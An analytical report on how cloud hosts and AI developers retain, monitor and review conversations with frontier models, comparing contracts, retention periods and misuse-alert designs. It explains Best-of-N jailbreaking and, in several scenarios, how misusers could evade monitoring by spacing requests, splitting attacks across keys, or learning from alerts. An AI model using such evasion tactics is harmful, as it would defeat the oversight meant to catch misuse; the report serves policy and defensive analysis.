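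Customers who chose `provider_data_share` in June do not have to change it, but AWS recommends switching to `aws_review`, which describes what AWS now does. Until they switch, their setting still permits sharing. AWS could rely on that permission if it resumed sending text to developers, though it would probably want to restore the deleted contract language first.

### Why Anthropic wants every conversation stored

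Anthropic says some attacks, such as Best-of-N jailbreaking, become visible only across many requests. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get past the model's safeguards.

In an invented case, each version has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, and an attacker sends 300.

- Chance that at least one works: 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.
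- Expected number that work: 1% of 300, or 3.

Anthropic's other examples are state espionage and data extortion, in which criminals steal files and demand money to keep them private. A program that compares a month of small programming tasks might detect that they all involve the same victim's network.

AWS keeps only the flagged traffic for OpenAI's models, and programs examine it later. AWS does not mention human review for these models, and eligible customers can ask it to store nothing. AWS does not say on its retention page which mode OpenAI's models need, but `default` would fit the rule.

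The OpenAI rule would work fairly well against the 300 jailbreak attempts. If a classifier flagged the 297 failures, AWS would keep them, and hundreds of near-identical prompts from one account are easy to notice. But the other three may have succeeded because the classifier missed them, in which case AWS would have no record of what the attacker obtained, whereas with Fable 5.2 it would have a record of all 300 attempts.

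The difference is larger for the espionage campaign, which may never set off a classifier. AWS would have text to search only under the Fable rule, and its programs would still have to find a few suspicious requests among everyone else's.

Most of the people whose conversations are stored have done nothing wrong. In the earlier invented example, a platform handled a million requests a day and flagged about 1,018. Over 30 days, it would store about 30,500 requests if it kept only the flagged ones, or 30 million if it kept everything. Only 600 of those 30 million would be dangerous.

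OpenAI's newest models on Bedrock probably fall under the flagged-only rule too. The rule covers every OpenAI model except four with published weights, so AWS does not need to amend it for each release. AWS's August change log mentions GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber. Under the rule as written, AWS keeps only flagged traffic even from GPT-5.6 Cyber, while it keeps everything a customer sends to Fable 5.2, including requests to summarise a meeting. The amount AWS stores therefore depends on the developer's requirements as well as on what the model can do.

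The storage exemption for some approved Fable customers is meant to last until AWS and Anthropic offer a way to keep the monitoring data in storage the customer controls.

### What Anthropic's terms still allow

AWS's statement that Anthropic receives no content is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's contract. Under Section F of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the customer agrees that Anthropic may retain and review prompts, outputs and other data from Covered Models. For models used through a cloud platform, the terms add that Anthropic "will process such data" on the customer's behalf, and they name Bedrock as one of these platforms.

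Anthropic added this language for Covered Models. An earlier copy of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* stated, without exception, that Anthropic's technology did not give it access to customer content on Bedrock or Google's platform. The later text makes that promise subject to section F.

The two companies' statements can both be correct if Anthropic has reserved a right that it does not use on Bedrock. Anthropic tells Bedrock customers on its retention page that their data stays in AWS, which supports this reading. Section F applies to several platforms, and on some of them Anthropic does hold the data. Still, the wording "will process" is odd if Anthropic never receives the data from Bedrock.

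This matters to customers if AWS changes its current promise, which is in documentation it has rewritten once on this point. Anthropic's terms would already allow Anthropic to receive the text, and under section F customers agree to confirm that permission to the cloud company.

The companies also describe the storage period differently. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires storage for at least 30 days, and longer for conversations under a safety investigation. AWS promises to keep text for up to 30 days and does not mention an extension for investigations. AWS could meet both terms by deleting everything after exactly 30 days, but an investigator who opened a case on day 29 would then have one day to read the evidence.

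### How far AWS's change answers the critics

Farris mainly objected that Bedrock was no longer a neutral place between customers and developers. A German practitioner quoted in InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* called the sharing requirement a "deal breaker" and expected many European companies to agree. Another commenter, who held health data, had a business associate agreement with AWS, which American health organisations need before giving patient information to a supplier. The commenter didn't know whether Anthropic would sign one for data it received through Bedrock.

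Review by AWS resolves much of this. If no text reaches Anthropic, the health organisation has less need for a second agreement. European customers also have less reason to list Anthropic as a company that handles their data, though Anthropic's section F leaves some questions for their lawyers. The health organisation would still have to check that its agreement with AWS covers storage for 30 days and reading by AWS staff, which it did not have to consider with Opus 4.8.

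Farris also warned that sharing would expose European data to the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Changing the reviewer does little about this, because AWS is American too. With Fable 5.2, AWS has up to a month of conversations that it could be required to hand over, whereas it had none under zero data retention.

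Where the text is stored is another problem for European customers. Bedrock can send a request to another region that has spare capacity, and AWS then stores the text in the region that processed it. At launch, Fable 5.1 was available through one route limited to the United States and another that could use regions worldwide. A German company using the worldwide route could therefore have its conversations stored outside Europe, although AWS would be the only company reading them.

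The lack of warning angered Farris as much as the sharing did. Anyone with the right kind of access key could turn on sharing for a whole account with one command, before the security team knew the option existed. AWS had a way for organisations to block the change, but Farris said it had not published instructions when the model launched. Standard monitoring tools might also have missed the command because AWS logged it under a different name from ordinary Bedrock activity.

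AWS has since published examples of rules that block these settings. One lets an organisation accept storage but refuse human review, which also makes the Fable models unavailable. The examples help customers who already know about the settings. AWS handled `aws_review` little better than the first change, since it left both out of the change log.

Customers now have less information about the controls on reviewers than Anthropic gave them. Anthropic limits access to a small approved group and records every access in a log that reviewers can't alter. AWS's retention and abuse-detection pages don't describe comparable controls on the Amazon staff who read Fable conversations.

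### What happens after a reviewer confirms misuse

If the chemistry app from the previous section switched from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.2, AWS would store the text of the student's 12 weapons questions for up to 30 days. After a classifier flagged the questions, a reviewer could read them, see that they built on one another, and reject the 30 false alarms. Any answers that Opus 4.8 gave might be missing.

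AWS could then ask the company about its app or suspend its access. It has published nothing on whether it would also tell Anthropic that a reviewer had confirmed misuse. The abuse-detection page, the retention page and Anthropic's description of Covered Models do not mention such a report. The only outside reports AWS describes there concern images of child sexual abuse.

Clause 50.12.5, in the text that ConductAtlas recorded, allows AWS to share some information with Anthropic. AWS could probably report that a named account had broken the weapons rule 12 times, but not send the questions, so Anthropic would have to trust the reviewer's judgment.

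According to an older version of Anthropic's Bedrock terms, hosted by the company Contrast Security, AWS gave Anthropic usage data, excluding customers' content, to monitor compliance with Anthropic's usage policy. The old terms do not show whether AWS still sends this data or whether it has ever included a reviewer's findings.

AWS could meet the published requirement by reviewing the text and suspending the customer without telling Anthropic the result. That would be strange, because Anthropic's stated purpose is to detect patterns of misuse, and it would need to know about successful attacks to improve its classifiers. Its private contract with AWS may well provide for some kind of report.

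When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it promised the US government that it would investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and notify the appropriate officials. If the misuse occurs on Bedrock, AWS has the conversations, so Anthropic may not know there is anything to report.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon could use the scale to tell Anthropic about a dangerous technique without identifying a customer. Anthropic could then block the technique, but it would not know who had used it.

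## Safety alerts sent to the customer under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Many regulated companies wanted their own staff, not Anthropic's or a cloud company's, to read any conversation that a classifier had flagged. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it had developed with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to meet that demand. The customer stores its own conversations with Claude, software searches them for misuse, and the alerts go to the customer. This works well when someone has stolen a customer's access key, but badly when the customer itself is misusing the model.

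### From a conversation to an alert

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out the design, and Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds details from the later public beta. For a bank that uses Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock, the process would run roughly like this:

1. An employee sends a prompt. Classifiers check it in real time, and Claude answers.
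2. The prompt and output go into storage that the bank rents from AWS. The bank holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps a log of that access.
3. Software examines a rolling window of this traffic, meaning everything from the most recent days or weeks. It looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked the bank's credentials.
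4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The bank can collect it from its storage or feed it into the program its security team already uses to track alerts.
5. The bank's staff investigate. The Safety Case contains no prompts or outputs, so they have to look up the conversations in their own storage.

On Bedrock and on the Claude service that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring software and keeps the data in its own environment, so Anthropic never handles the customer's text. Anthropic runs the software on its own platform and on Claude Platform on AWS.

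Anthropic describes this as compatible with zero data retention because neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy once the text reaches the customer's storage. However, the text still exists there, and the monitoring would not work without it.

Anthropic has not announced how long the rolling window is. Help Net Security pointed out in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that the length matters because an attacker could hide by spacing out requests. The window is probably about 30 days on Bedrock, since AWS tells customers in the programme that it will eventually retain all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies, which could mean some delete it sooner.

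If the window is 30 days, an attacker who needs 60 related requests can send them evenly over 120 days, so that only 15 fall in any one window.

### Optional parts and availability

Customers can choose independently whether to store the data in their own cloud account, manage their own encryption keys, and have review fully automated. Anthropic says none of these choices changes the model's behaviour, price or request limits. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing the data and for each time software reads it.

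With fully automated review, nobody at Anthropic reads the conversations. This review is optional, so if a customer chooses only its own storage, people at the provider may still review its conversations. Pogorelec's simpler account of the beta says that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot review the content.

In September Anthropic planned to offer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on its own products, both Claude services on AWS, Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry, and aimed for broad availability in the autumn. On 4 November AWS's documentation still described customer-owned storage and keys on Bedrock as planned features. The system entered public beta later that month, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026).

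By 25 November the beta covered Anthropic's own developer platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Claude on Google Cloud, and support for Microsoft Foundry was "coming soon". Anthropic checks whether each organisation is eligible, and its request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that applying does not guarantee access. At the start of December 2026, most customers using the Fable models on Bedrock were therefore probably still under the standard rule, with AWS storing their conversations.

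### Why banks wanted their own reviewers

More than 100 customers helped design the system, including Mastercard, Visa, Comcast, Salesforce and the accounting firm KPMG. Anthropic also worked with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Eight of its members spent months considering who would hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at a conversation.

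These companies generally accepted that monitoring was useful. They already watch their employees for signs of wrongdoing, and Anthropic says they wanted help doing the same for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. But they objected to outsiders reading the results. A bank's conversations may contain details of a merger that only a small team is allowed to know about. Law firms have to protect privileged advice, and drug companies have reports of side effects that only certain people may see. The companies' own reviewers already have the training and clearance to handle this material.

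Storage was a separate problem because, if Anthropic held the text, a bank would have to add Anthropic to its list of trusted data suppliers, notify its customers and change their contracts. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, said the new system gave the bank what it had asked for: "our logs stay in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys."

Using the customer's own reviewers also has a practical advantage. A bank, for example, knows which employee uses a given key, whether she was at work at the time of the alert and whether her team tests the bank's defences, while an outside reviewer would have to ask. But the bank has to pay people to work through the alerts, most of which may be false.

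The companies consulted were mostly large and heavily regulated, and Help Net Security noted that they were a self-selected group of buyers, not a survey of the market. They would naturally design a system for an honest customer with a competent security team. A twelve-person software company might receive the same Safety Case and have nobody who knows what to do with it.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI had announced a similar system 13 days earlier, on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls it Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations, which stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store these conversations on its own computers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

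The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets a short signal with the type and severity of the activity, which it can use to decide whether to take enforcement action. OpenAI's staff don't see the conversation, except for images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for staff to review and report. Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can investigate using their own records and choose to share some of them in an appeal.

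| | Standard rule for Fable on Bedrock | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Bedrock | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the text | AWS | Customer | Customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| Receives the alert | AWS | Customer | Customer, with type and severity also going to OpenAI |
| Can read flagged text | AWS's reviewers | Customer's staff | Customer's staff |

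About a week before Anthropic's announcement, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research compared OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's 30-day rule in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert. Anthropic then proposed giving the customer both the case and the alert.

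Gogia considered OpenAI's design feasible and thought verification would be the hard part. For instance, OpenAI would know that a hospital's account had produced a severe alert about biology, but it could not check for itself whether the hospital was studying a vaccine.

OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August. It began a wider rollout on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective. OpenAI's announcement concerns customers of its own API and does not mention Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, so it is unclear whether customers who buy OpenAI's models from a host can use the system.

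### A thief with a bank's access key

In a hypothetical example, a bank's analysts send 8,000 requests a day to Fable 5.2 through Bedrock. A thief gets one analyst's access key and uses it to send 40 requests a night for two weeks. Each request is a small programming task that looks harmless on its own.

The thief adds only 0.5% to the bank's traffic, so the daily total looks normal. Classifiers that judge one request at a time may also find nothing, and with zero data retention the provider would then discard each request before the next one arrived.

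Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the bank stores all 560 requests. The software can detect that one key is active every night and that all its requests concern the same outside company's network. It sends the bank a Safety Case. The bank's staff read the requests, ask the analyst, learn that she was asleep and cancel the key. AWS and Anthropic don't need to read anything, and the bank has a strong reason to act quickly because it is paying for the thief's requests.

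The system should help in the same way when an employee misuses the model, as long as the alert doesn't go to that employee. It can also catch an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database. In each case, the customer wants to stop the activity on its account.

The bank needs to protect the alerts and the stored text. If the stolen key also gives access to the storage, the thief could read the alert or delete the evidence. A careful bank would keep the monitoring data in a separate account that an analyst's key could not open.

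The design may work less well against a thief who has keys from several companies. Anthropic argues that investigators need to compare activity "across time and accounts", but this system keeps each customer's conversations apart. If the thief sends 60 requests, split evenly among keys from ten companies, each company stores only six, which may not be enough to reveal the attack. Anthropic has not explained whether its software, or the cloud company's, can compare patterns between customers without combining their text.

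### A customer that is itself the culprit

Suppose an engineering company's head of security has his team use Fable 5.2 to break into a rival's network. The monitoring software correctly connects 200 requests from four accounts, identifies the pattern and sends a Safety Case to the company's security team, which reports to the same head of security.

A customer who is misusing a model learns from the alert that the software has detected the misuse. The customer can then stop, or divide the work among more accounts and see whether another alert arrives. Repeated alerts would help the customer learn what the software detects. The customer also controls the stored conversations and decides who may read them.

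Anthropic's eligibility check gives some protection, since a criminal group with a newly formed company would probably fail it. An established engineering company might pass and misuse the model later, because checking an organisation in advance reveals little about what its managers will do. Among large, regulated companies, misuse by management is probably much rarer than key theft, but it could be serious, and the company has no reason to report itself.

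Anthropic's best answer is in its description of the temporary zero-retention arrangement, where it says that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic even under that arrangement. The same presumably holds for customers who store their own data, since the optional parts do not change how the model behaves. If the head of security asks Fable for a complete piece of ransomware, a classifier that he cannot turn off can block the request immediately.

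This answers the concern about single, obvious requests. But the head of security would split the attack into harmless-looking requests, which real-time classifiers can miss. If the pattern is visible only in the stored conversations, the alert goes to him, according to the published descriptions, which mention no copy for Anthropic or AWS.

Anthropic normally does more than this. Its *Threat Intelligence* page describes investigators who review the activity, identify who is responsible where they can, and ban the accounts involved. They also use tips from partners and public sources, so a complaint from the rival could still lead them to this company, though Anthropic would have no stored text to examine.

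Anthropic has not said what happens when a customer ignores an alert. AWS has a general right to suspend a customer who doesn't answer its emails, but it would need to know about the alert before it could ask the customer about it. AWS runs the software that creates alerts on Bedrock, so it could easily record that one exists, but it is unclear whether it does or whether anyone at AWS would see the record.

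OpenAI's design handles both problems better. OpenAI would receive the type and severity of the alert about the engineering company, and could suspend the account without reading any conversations. It might also suspend an innocent company whose business is testing networks, but that company could appeal and share its records.

Anthropic could adopt something similar while keeping the privacy its customers asked for. The alert already contains no prompts or outputs, so AWS could be notified if a severe case was still open after, say, seven days. For the worst categories, AWS could be notified immediately, before the suspect had time to respond. OpenAI's customers accept disclosure of the category, though a bank might object that even this reveals something about its work.

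### The temporary exception

Until the new system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with ordinary zero data retention. The exception first covered Fable 5 and 5.1 and now also covers 5.2. AWS has told eligible Bedrock customers that the exception lasts through 31 December 2026.

The exception fits poorly with Anthropic's reason for storing conversations. In the announcement of the exception, Anthropic wrote that it was "not sufficient" to analyse each interaction separately and then discard it immediately. Yet that is the only automated analysis Anthropic describes under the exception, which could last for four months.

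Anthropic limits the risk by choosing which customers get the exception and usually restricting it to their internal applications. That would exclude an app like the chemistry one, because its students are outside the customer's organization. But some products built on Claude can offer zero retention to their own business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic can also change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

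These limits do little about stolen credentials. Anthropic reported cases in which someone had stolen or misused enterprise customers' credentials, and said these cases were hard to detect without monitoring traffic. The bank in the earlier example would probably qualify for the exception. If the thief took the analyst's key in October, nobody would search two weeks of requests for a pattern. The bank might still have its own log and notice the odd hours, but it would get no Safety Case, and Anthropic can't withdraw the exception over misuse it doesn't discover.

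The classifier scores Anthropic keeps on its own services may fill part of that gap, since hundreds of failed attempts to get past the safeguards could still stand out. The scores would help much less with 560 ordinary-looking requests that no classifier had flagged.

The exception weakens any claim that 30 days of storage is necessary for every customer, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong about needing stored data. Anthropic may have decided that a few months of weaker detection was acceptable for organisations it had checked, particularly if they could not otherwise use its best models. It has not published how much misuse it expected to miss or how many customers received the exception.

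AWS says that after the exception ends on Bedrock, it will retain all of these customers' Fable traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. Customers who have set up their own storage by then should be able to keep the text there. AWS has not said what happens to eligible customers who have not set up storage. They would presumably have to let AWS store the text under the standard rule or go back to a model such as Opus 4.8.

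## Google Cloud's separate safety agreement for the most capable models

Google Cloud customers must accept a separate agreement before using Claude Fable or Claude Mythos. Under this agreement, Google normally stores every conversation with these models for up to 30 days. For most of its own models, Google stores only suspicious prompts, and customers with a negotiated contract are exempt from that too. In late November 2026, Google was still telling customers that they had to share Fable 5 conversations with Anthropic, while Anthropic said the stored data stayed in Google's cloud.

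### Ordinary monitoring

Google runs classifiers on the use of its generative AI services. If they detect suspicious activity that needs investigating, Google may log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days. Authorised employees may read the flagged prompts and ask the customer for an explanation. Google may suspend a customer who doesn't fix the problem or whose abuse is severe. Google Cloud describes this process in its abuse-monitoring documentation of 23 November 2026.

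The log includes prompts but not outputs. If the chemistry app from the earlier example used one of Google's Gemini models, a reviewer might read the student's 12 weapons questions almost three months later but not learn whether Gemini had answered them.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to older Claude models. In August, Google Cloud listed its "Generative AI Services" as covered, without excluding other companies' models. By 23 November, it had put the process under a heading for Google's own models. Ordinary use of Claude Opus 4.8 also falls outside the stricter agreement, so Google, much like AWS, probably keeps none of the text from that use to look for abuse.

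### Why large customers are exempt

Section 4.3 of Google's online terms gives it permission to log suspicious prompts. The version dated 13 October 2025 excludes customers who signed an offline version of the contract (Google Cloud, 2025). A bank that negotiated a Google Cloud Master Agreement has therefore not given this permission, unless its own contract includes something similar. Google describes such customers as exempt "by default".

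The exemption used to be wider. In September 2025, Google Cloud also exempted customers who paid by invoice and let others request an exception through a form. It had removed the invoice exemption by August 2026 and the form by 23 November.

Google has not made clear whether its classifiers still run on exempt customers' traffic. If they do, Google has scores without text, as AWS does with Opus 4.8. The gap could be large because these customers probably send much of the traffic. In the earlier invented example, a platform handled a million requests a day and its classifier caught 18 dangerous ones. Suppose exempt customers send 70% of the requests:

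- If their requests are as likely to be dangerous as anyone else's, Google has no text for about 13 of the 18.
- If their requests are half as likely to be dangerous, it has no text for about 10.

A criminal who opens a new account gains nothing from the exemption, because new accounts normally fall under the online terms. The exemption matters more when someone steals a large company's access key, or when one of the company's employees or end users misuses the model. Google would then depend on the company's own records, as AWS does, but Google's logging feature for customers is off by default, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

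Google knows who its large customers are, and they have the same reasons as the banks that Anthropic consulted for keeping outsiders away from their conversations. A bank that uses Fable has those reasons too, but Google does not grant the exemption automatically for Fable.

### What the addendum adds

Google labels some models and features "Advanced AI" and makes customers accept an extra contract before using them. Under the 30 July 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, the customer instructs Google to store prompts and outputs outside the customer's account for up to 30 days. Google may examine them with automated tools and, where necessary, have authorised people read them. Google also promises 30 days' notice before applying the label to a generally available feature that customers already use.

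The addendum takes precedence over the customer's earlier choices and the rest of its contract with Google. A bank's master agreement therefore doesn't prevent its Fable conversations from being stored or reviewed by humans, unless Google has agreed otherwise in writing.

Google added that exception in July. The 27 May version had no such exception and allowed storage for up to 60 days. Fable 5 came out between the two versions, on 9 June, as Google announced in *Claude Fable 5* (Gerstenhaber, 2026). For the model's first seven weeks, Google's contract therefore allowed Google to keep conversations for twice the 30 days Anthropic required.

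By 23 November Google also had an intermediate arrangement for one version of its own Gemini 4 Argon, which it calls "Cyber Permissive".

| | Ordinary Google models | Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Other developers' Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Google may store | Prompts, after suspicious activity | Prompts and outputs | All prompts and outputs |
| Longest storage | 90 days | 30 days | 30 days |
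| Where | Google's logs | The customer's environment | Outside the customer's account |
| Master-agreement customers | Exempt from logging | Exempt from human review | Covered, unless Google agrees otherwise |

A customer with a master agreement therefore gets more privacy with Google's own cybersecurity model than with Fable. Google may still search the Gemini logs automatically, including by making anonymised fragments of the text and looking for usage patterns.

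The Advanced AI list includes every version of Fable and Mythos. It also includes Opus 4.7 and later, and Sonnet 5 and later, but only when a customer turns on a setting for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which serves vetted security professionals. A security company could use the same Opus model in two projects and be subject to the addendum's full logging only in the project with that setting turned on.

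Between August and 23 November, Google Cloud added OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna families. Google therefore normally stores all traffic to these models, while AWS stores only flagged traffic. OpenAI's requirements alone can't easily explain that difference, so each host probably has some choice in how much it stores.

Google's general rule is that Advanced AI logs stay in the region the customer selected, but according to its zero-data-retention documentation of 29 November, Google Cloud stores the logs for OpenAI's flagship models in the United States.

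A customer that wants Google to store none of the text from these OpenAI models must ask its Google account team, which submits the request to OpenAI. An existing approval on OpenAI's own service doesn't count. If OpenAI agrees, Google stops storing the text and no longer requires the addendum for the approved project, though it still records token counts and other billing data. Some customers have a similar temporary exemption for Fable.

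### Who accepts, and how an administrator can prevent it

A customer accepts the addendum once for each project, through Google's web console. The person accepting it must have the `aiplatform.consents.update` permission, which is part of the platform's administrator role, and must confirm that they have authority to bind the organisation. Google's software can check the permission but probably can't verify that authority, so an engineer with administrator rights could accept 30 days of storage without asking the company's lawyers.

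Google Cloud administrators can prevent this by limiting who has the permission or by blocking the Advanced AI models altogether. If a company buys through a reseller under its own contract, the reseller must impose equivalent obligations and let Google enforce them.

Customers need to do more than give this one acceptance to use Fable 5. In setup instructions from 27 October, Google Cloud told customers who are on its online terms to answer questions about their company and intended use, accept Anthropic's terms, and then turn on sharing with Anthropic in each location where they use the model.

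An administrator can also restrict sharing through its own permission, `aiplatform.endpoints.setPublisherModelConfig`, or by putting the project inside VPC Service Controls, a Google feature that isolates a project's data. Google blocks sharing from such projects by default, and a customer who wants it has to file a support request. These controls are better than those Farris criticised at the Bedrock launch.

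### Does Anthropic receive the conversations?

The addendum does not mention giving data to a developer. It allows review by "authorized personnel" but doesn't say whose. It limits use of the text to checking that customers use the model safely and follow the rules. Those rules include other contractual limits on use, so Google can probably look for violations of Anthropic's usage policy as well as its own.

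In a 17 July version of its technical documentation, Google Cloud explained that some developers require a tamper-proof log for their safety teams, and that once a customer turns on sharing, prompts and outputs go to the developer in real time. Anthropic has consistently described the same service differently.

| Date of the text | Company | What it told customers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Retained data stays in Google's cloud |
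| 17 July | Google | Shared conversations reach the developer in real time |
| August | Google | Customers must share Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic |
| 23 October | Anthropic | Retained data stays in Google's cloud |
| 27 October | Google | Customers must turn on sharing for Fable 5 in each location |
| 23 November | Google | Customers must share Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic |
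| 4 December | Anthropic | Retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment |

Both companies could be right if Anthropic's staff read the text on Google's computers. But Google blocks sharing from projects whose data it confines to a protected area, which suggests that sharing moves the text outside that area. Alternatively, "retained data" might mean only the 30-day copy, which stays with Google while Anthropic receives a second copy as each conversation happens. Anthropic's sentence would then be true but misleading to a customer deciding whether to let Anthropic see its data.

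Google's documentation may also be out of date. AWS had stopped sharing by 1 September, and Anthropic might have dropped the requirement for Google too. In the sentence that requires customers to share, Google lists only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although newer versions of both exist. However, Google changed other parts of the same page after August. In August it said it ran the tools that search Advanced AI logs, and by 23 November it said that "Google and Model Providers" ran them.

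Google's account is more likely to be correct for Fable 5 because it gives exact setup steps and is consistent with section F of Anthropic's terms. The position for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 is less clear. It is also hard to reconcile with Google's marketing, since on 9 November Google Cloud was recommending its "Google managed" Claude service to customers who want "in-boundary data processing".

If sharing works as Google describes, Anthropic can detect things on Google's platform that it can't on Bedrock, such as someone trying the same jailbreak through a Google customer's account and through Anthropic's own service. A tamper-proof log would also prevent the dishonest head of security described in the previous section from deleting the evidence. He might still be able to turn off sharing with one command before he started. Google's instructions for that command don't mention whether Fable 5 then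 stops answering.

### What Google has to do about misuse

Google's main duties under the addendum are to use the text only for safety and compliance, delete it afterwards, and give notice before extending the Advanced AI label. The addendum does not require Google to act on anything it finds.

Under section 4.1 of Google's October 2025 online terms, Google "will notify the Customer" and ask for a correction if it becomes aware that a customer or end user is violating its acceptable use policy. If the customer doesn't fix the problem within 24 hours, Google may suspend the service. AWS's equivalent clause gives the customer two business days.

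Section 4.2 allows Google to suspend a customer immediately for several reasons, including suspected access by an outsider and any breach of section 3.3, which forbids violations of the acceptable use policy. So without first warning the head of security, Google could cut off the engineering company that used Fable to attack a rival. It could also immediately suspend a stolen account. The customer must promptly report any unauthorised use it discovers.

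Google Cloud's duty to notify covers violations of Google's policy, so a customer who broke only one of Anthropic's rules might not trigger it. Google Cloud owes the notice to the customer and has no matching duty to tell the developer. Customers with master agreements have their own contracts, which may contain different duties.

A report from Google may matter less for Fable 5, because the sharing arrangement lets Anthropic examine the conversations itself. OpenAI is in a weaker position. Google's zero-data-retention documentation describes only one exchange with OpenAI about individual customers, the request for approval to store none of their conversations. OpenAI may therefore know which Google customers have made that request, but not which ones Google has suspended for misuse.

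## Microsoft Foundry's two monitoring arrangements

On Foundry, Microsoft looks for misuse of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic looks for misuse of Claude. Microsoft sells the GPT models as its own service, but it sells Claude through its marketplace on Anthropic's terms. If a company uses both GPT and Claude from one Microsoft account, neither Microsoft nor Anthropic sees all of the company's conversations, and no published term requires either to tell the other about suspected misuse.

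### Direct and marketplace models

Some models on the platform are sold "directly by Azure", Microsoft's cloud business. These include all of the platform's OpenAI models and selected ones from Cohere, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, according to Microsoft's model list. Microsoft runs these models, bills customers for them and provides support.

The rest come from "partners and community", and Microsoft classes them as Non-Microsoft Products. Under the August 2026 version of Microsoft's general terms, *For Online Services*, the publisher's terms govern these products. Microsoft accepts no responsibility for them, even when it collects the payment.

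A customer can't tell from this classification alone who handles its text. Microsoft hosts many models from other companies through what it calls a serverless API. Microsoft is the data processor for those models, meaning it handles the text on the customer's behalf, but Anthropic is the data processor for Claude.

### How Microsoft monitors the models it sells

An April 2026 copy of Microsoft's abuse-monitoring page describes these steps for direct models:

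1. Classifiers score prompts and outputs by type of harm and severity.
2. Other software looks for patterns in the customer's use. It considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts, for example, raise the score.
3. An AI model may review a sample of the flagged text to check whether the first two steps were right.
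4. If the AI reviewer isn't confident enough, or isn't available, a Microsoft employee may read the text.
5. Once Microsoft has confirmed enough abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem.
6. Microsoft may suspend or end access if the customer does not fix the problem, or if the abuse is severe or keeps happening.

A separate filter can block harmful content while the user waits.

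Microsoft added the AI reviewer to its documentation in November 2024. Its data page covered only OpenAI's models until October 2025, when Microsoft extended it to all direct models.

Suppose the chemistry app from the earlier example used a GPT model and produced the same 42 flags in a week, 12 of them from the student asking about weapons. If Microsoft reviewed a random sample of ten:

- Expected number from the student: 10 × 12/42, or about three.
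- Chance of missing him completely: about 2%.

Even a small sample would probably catch him, and the reviewer would have the text of his questions. But Microsoft has not published how large its samples are or how it picks them.

Microsoft also keeps more text than AWS keeps for most Bedrock models. Under the September 2026 version of its product terms, Microsoft "will temporarily store" prompts and outputs from direct models to monitor for abuse. The terms don't limit this storage to flagged text or specify how many days it lasts. According to Microsoft's data page, employees may read only text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. After a manager approves access, they use secured computers to look up individual requests. Reviewers for models deployed in the European Economic Area work there.

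As on Bedrock, the warning goes to the customer. That customer may be responsible for the misuse or may be a victim of theft, as in the Storm-2139 case that Microsoft took to court.

Microsoft's general terms leave it a lot of discretion. Microsoft "may" run classifiers, and it "may" limit access if it has a reasonable basis to believe a customer has broken its rules. Its clearest duty is to give reasonable notice before suspending a service under its acceptable use policy, unless it believes it must act immediately. Microsoft doesn't promise in these terms to find misuse or report it to a model's developer.

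### Which customers can have the monitoring reduced

Customers and partners can apply for "modified abuse monitoring" only if a Microsoft account team manages them or they belong to an eligible programme. Under this arrangement, Microsoft does not store their text for abuse monitoring or have staff review it. The eligibility criteria are stricter for some advanced models.

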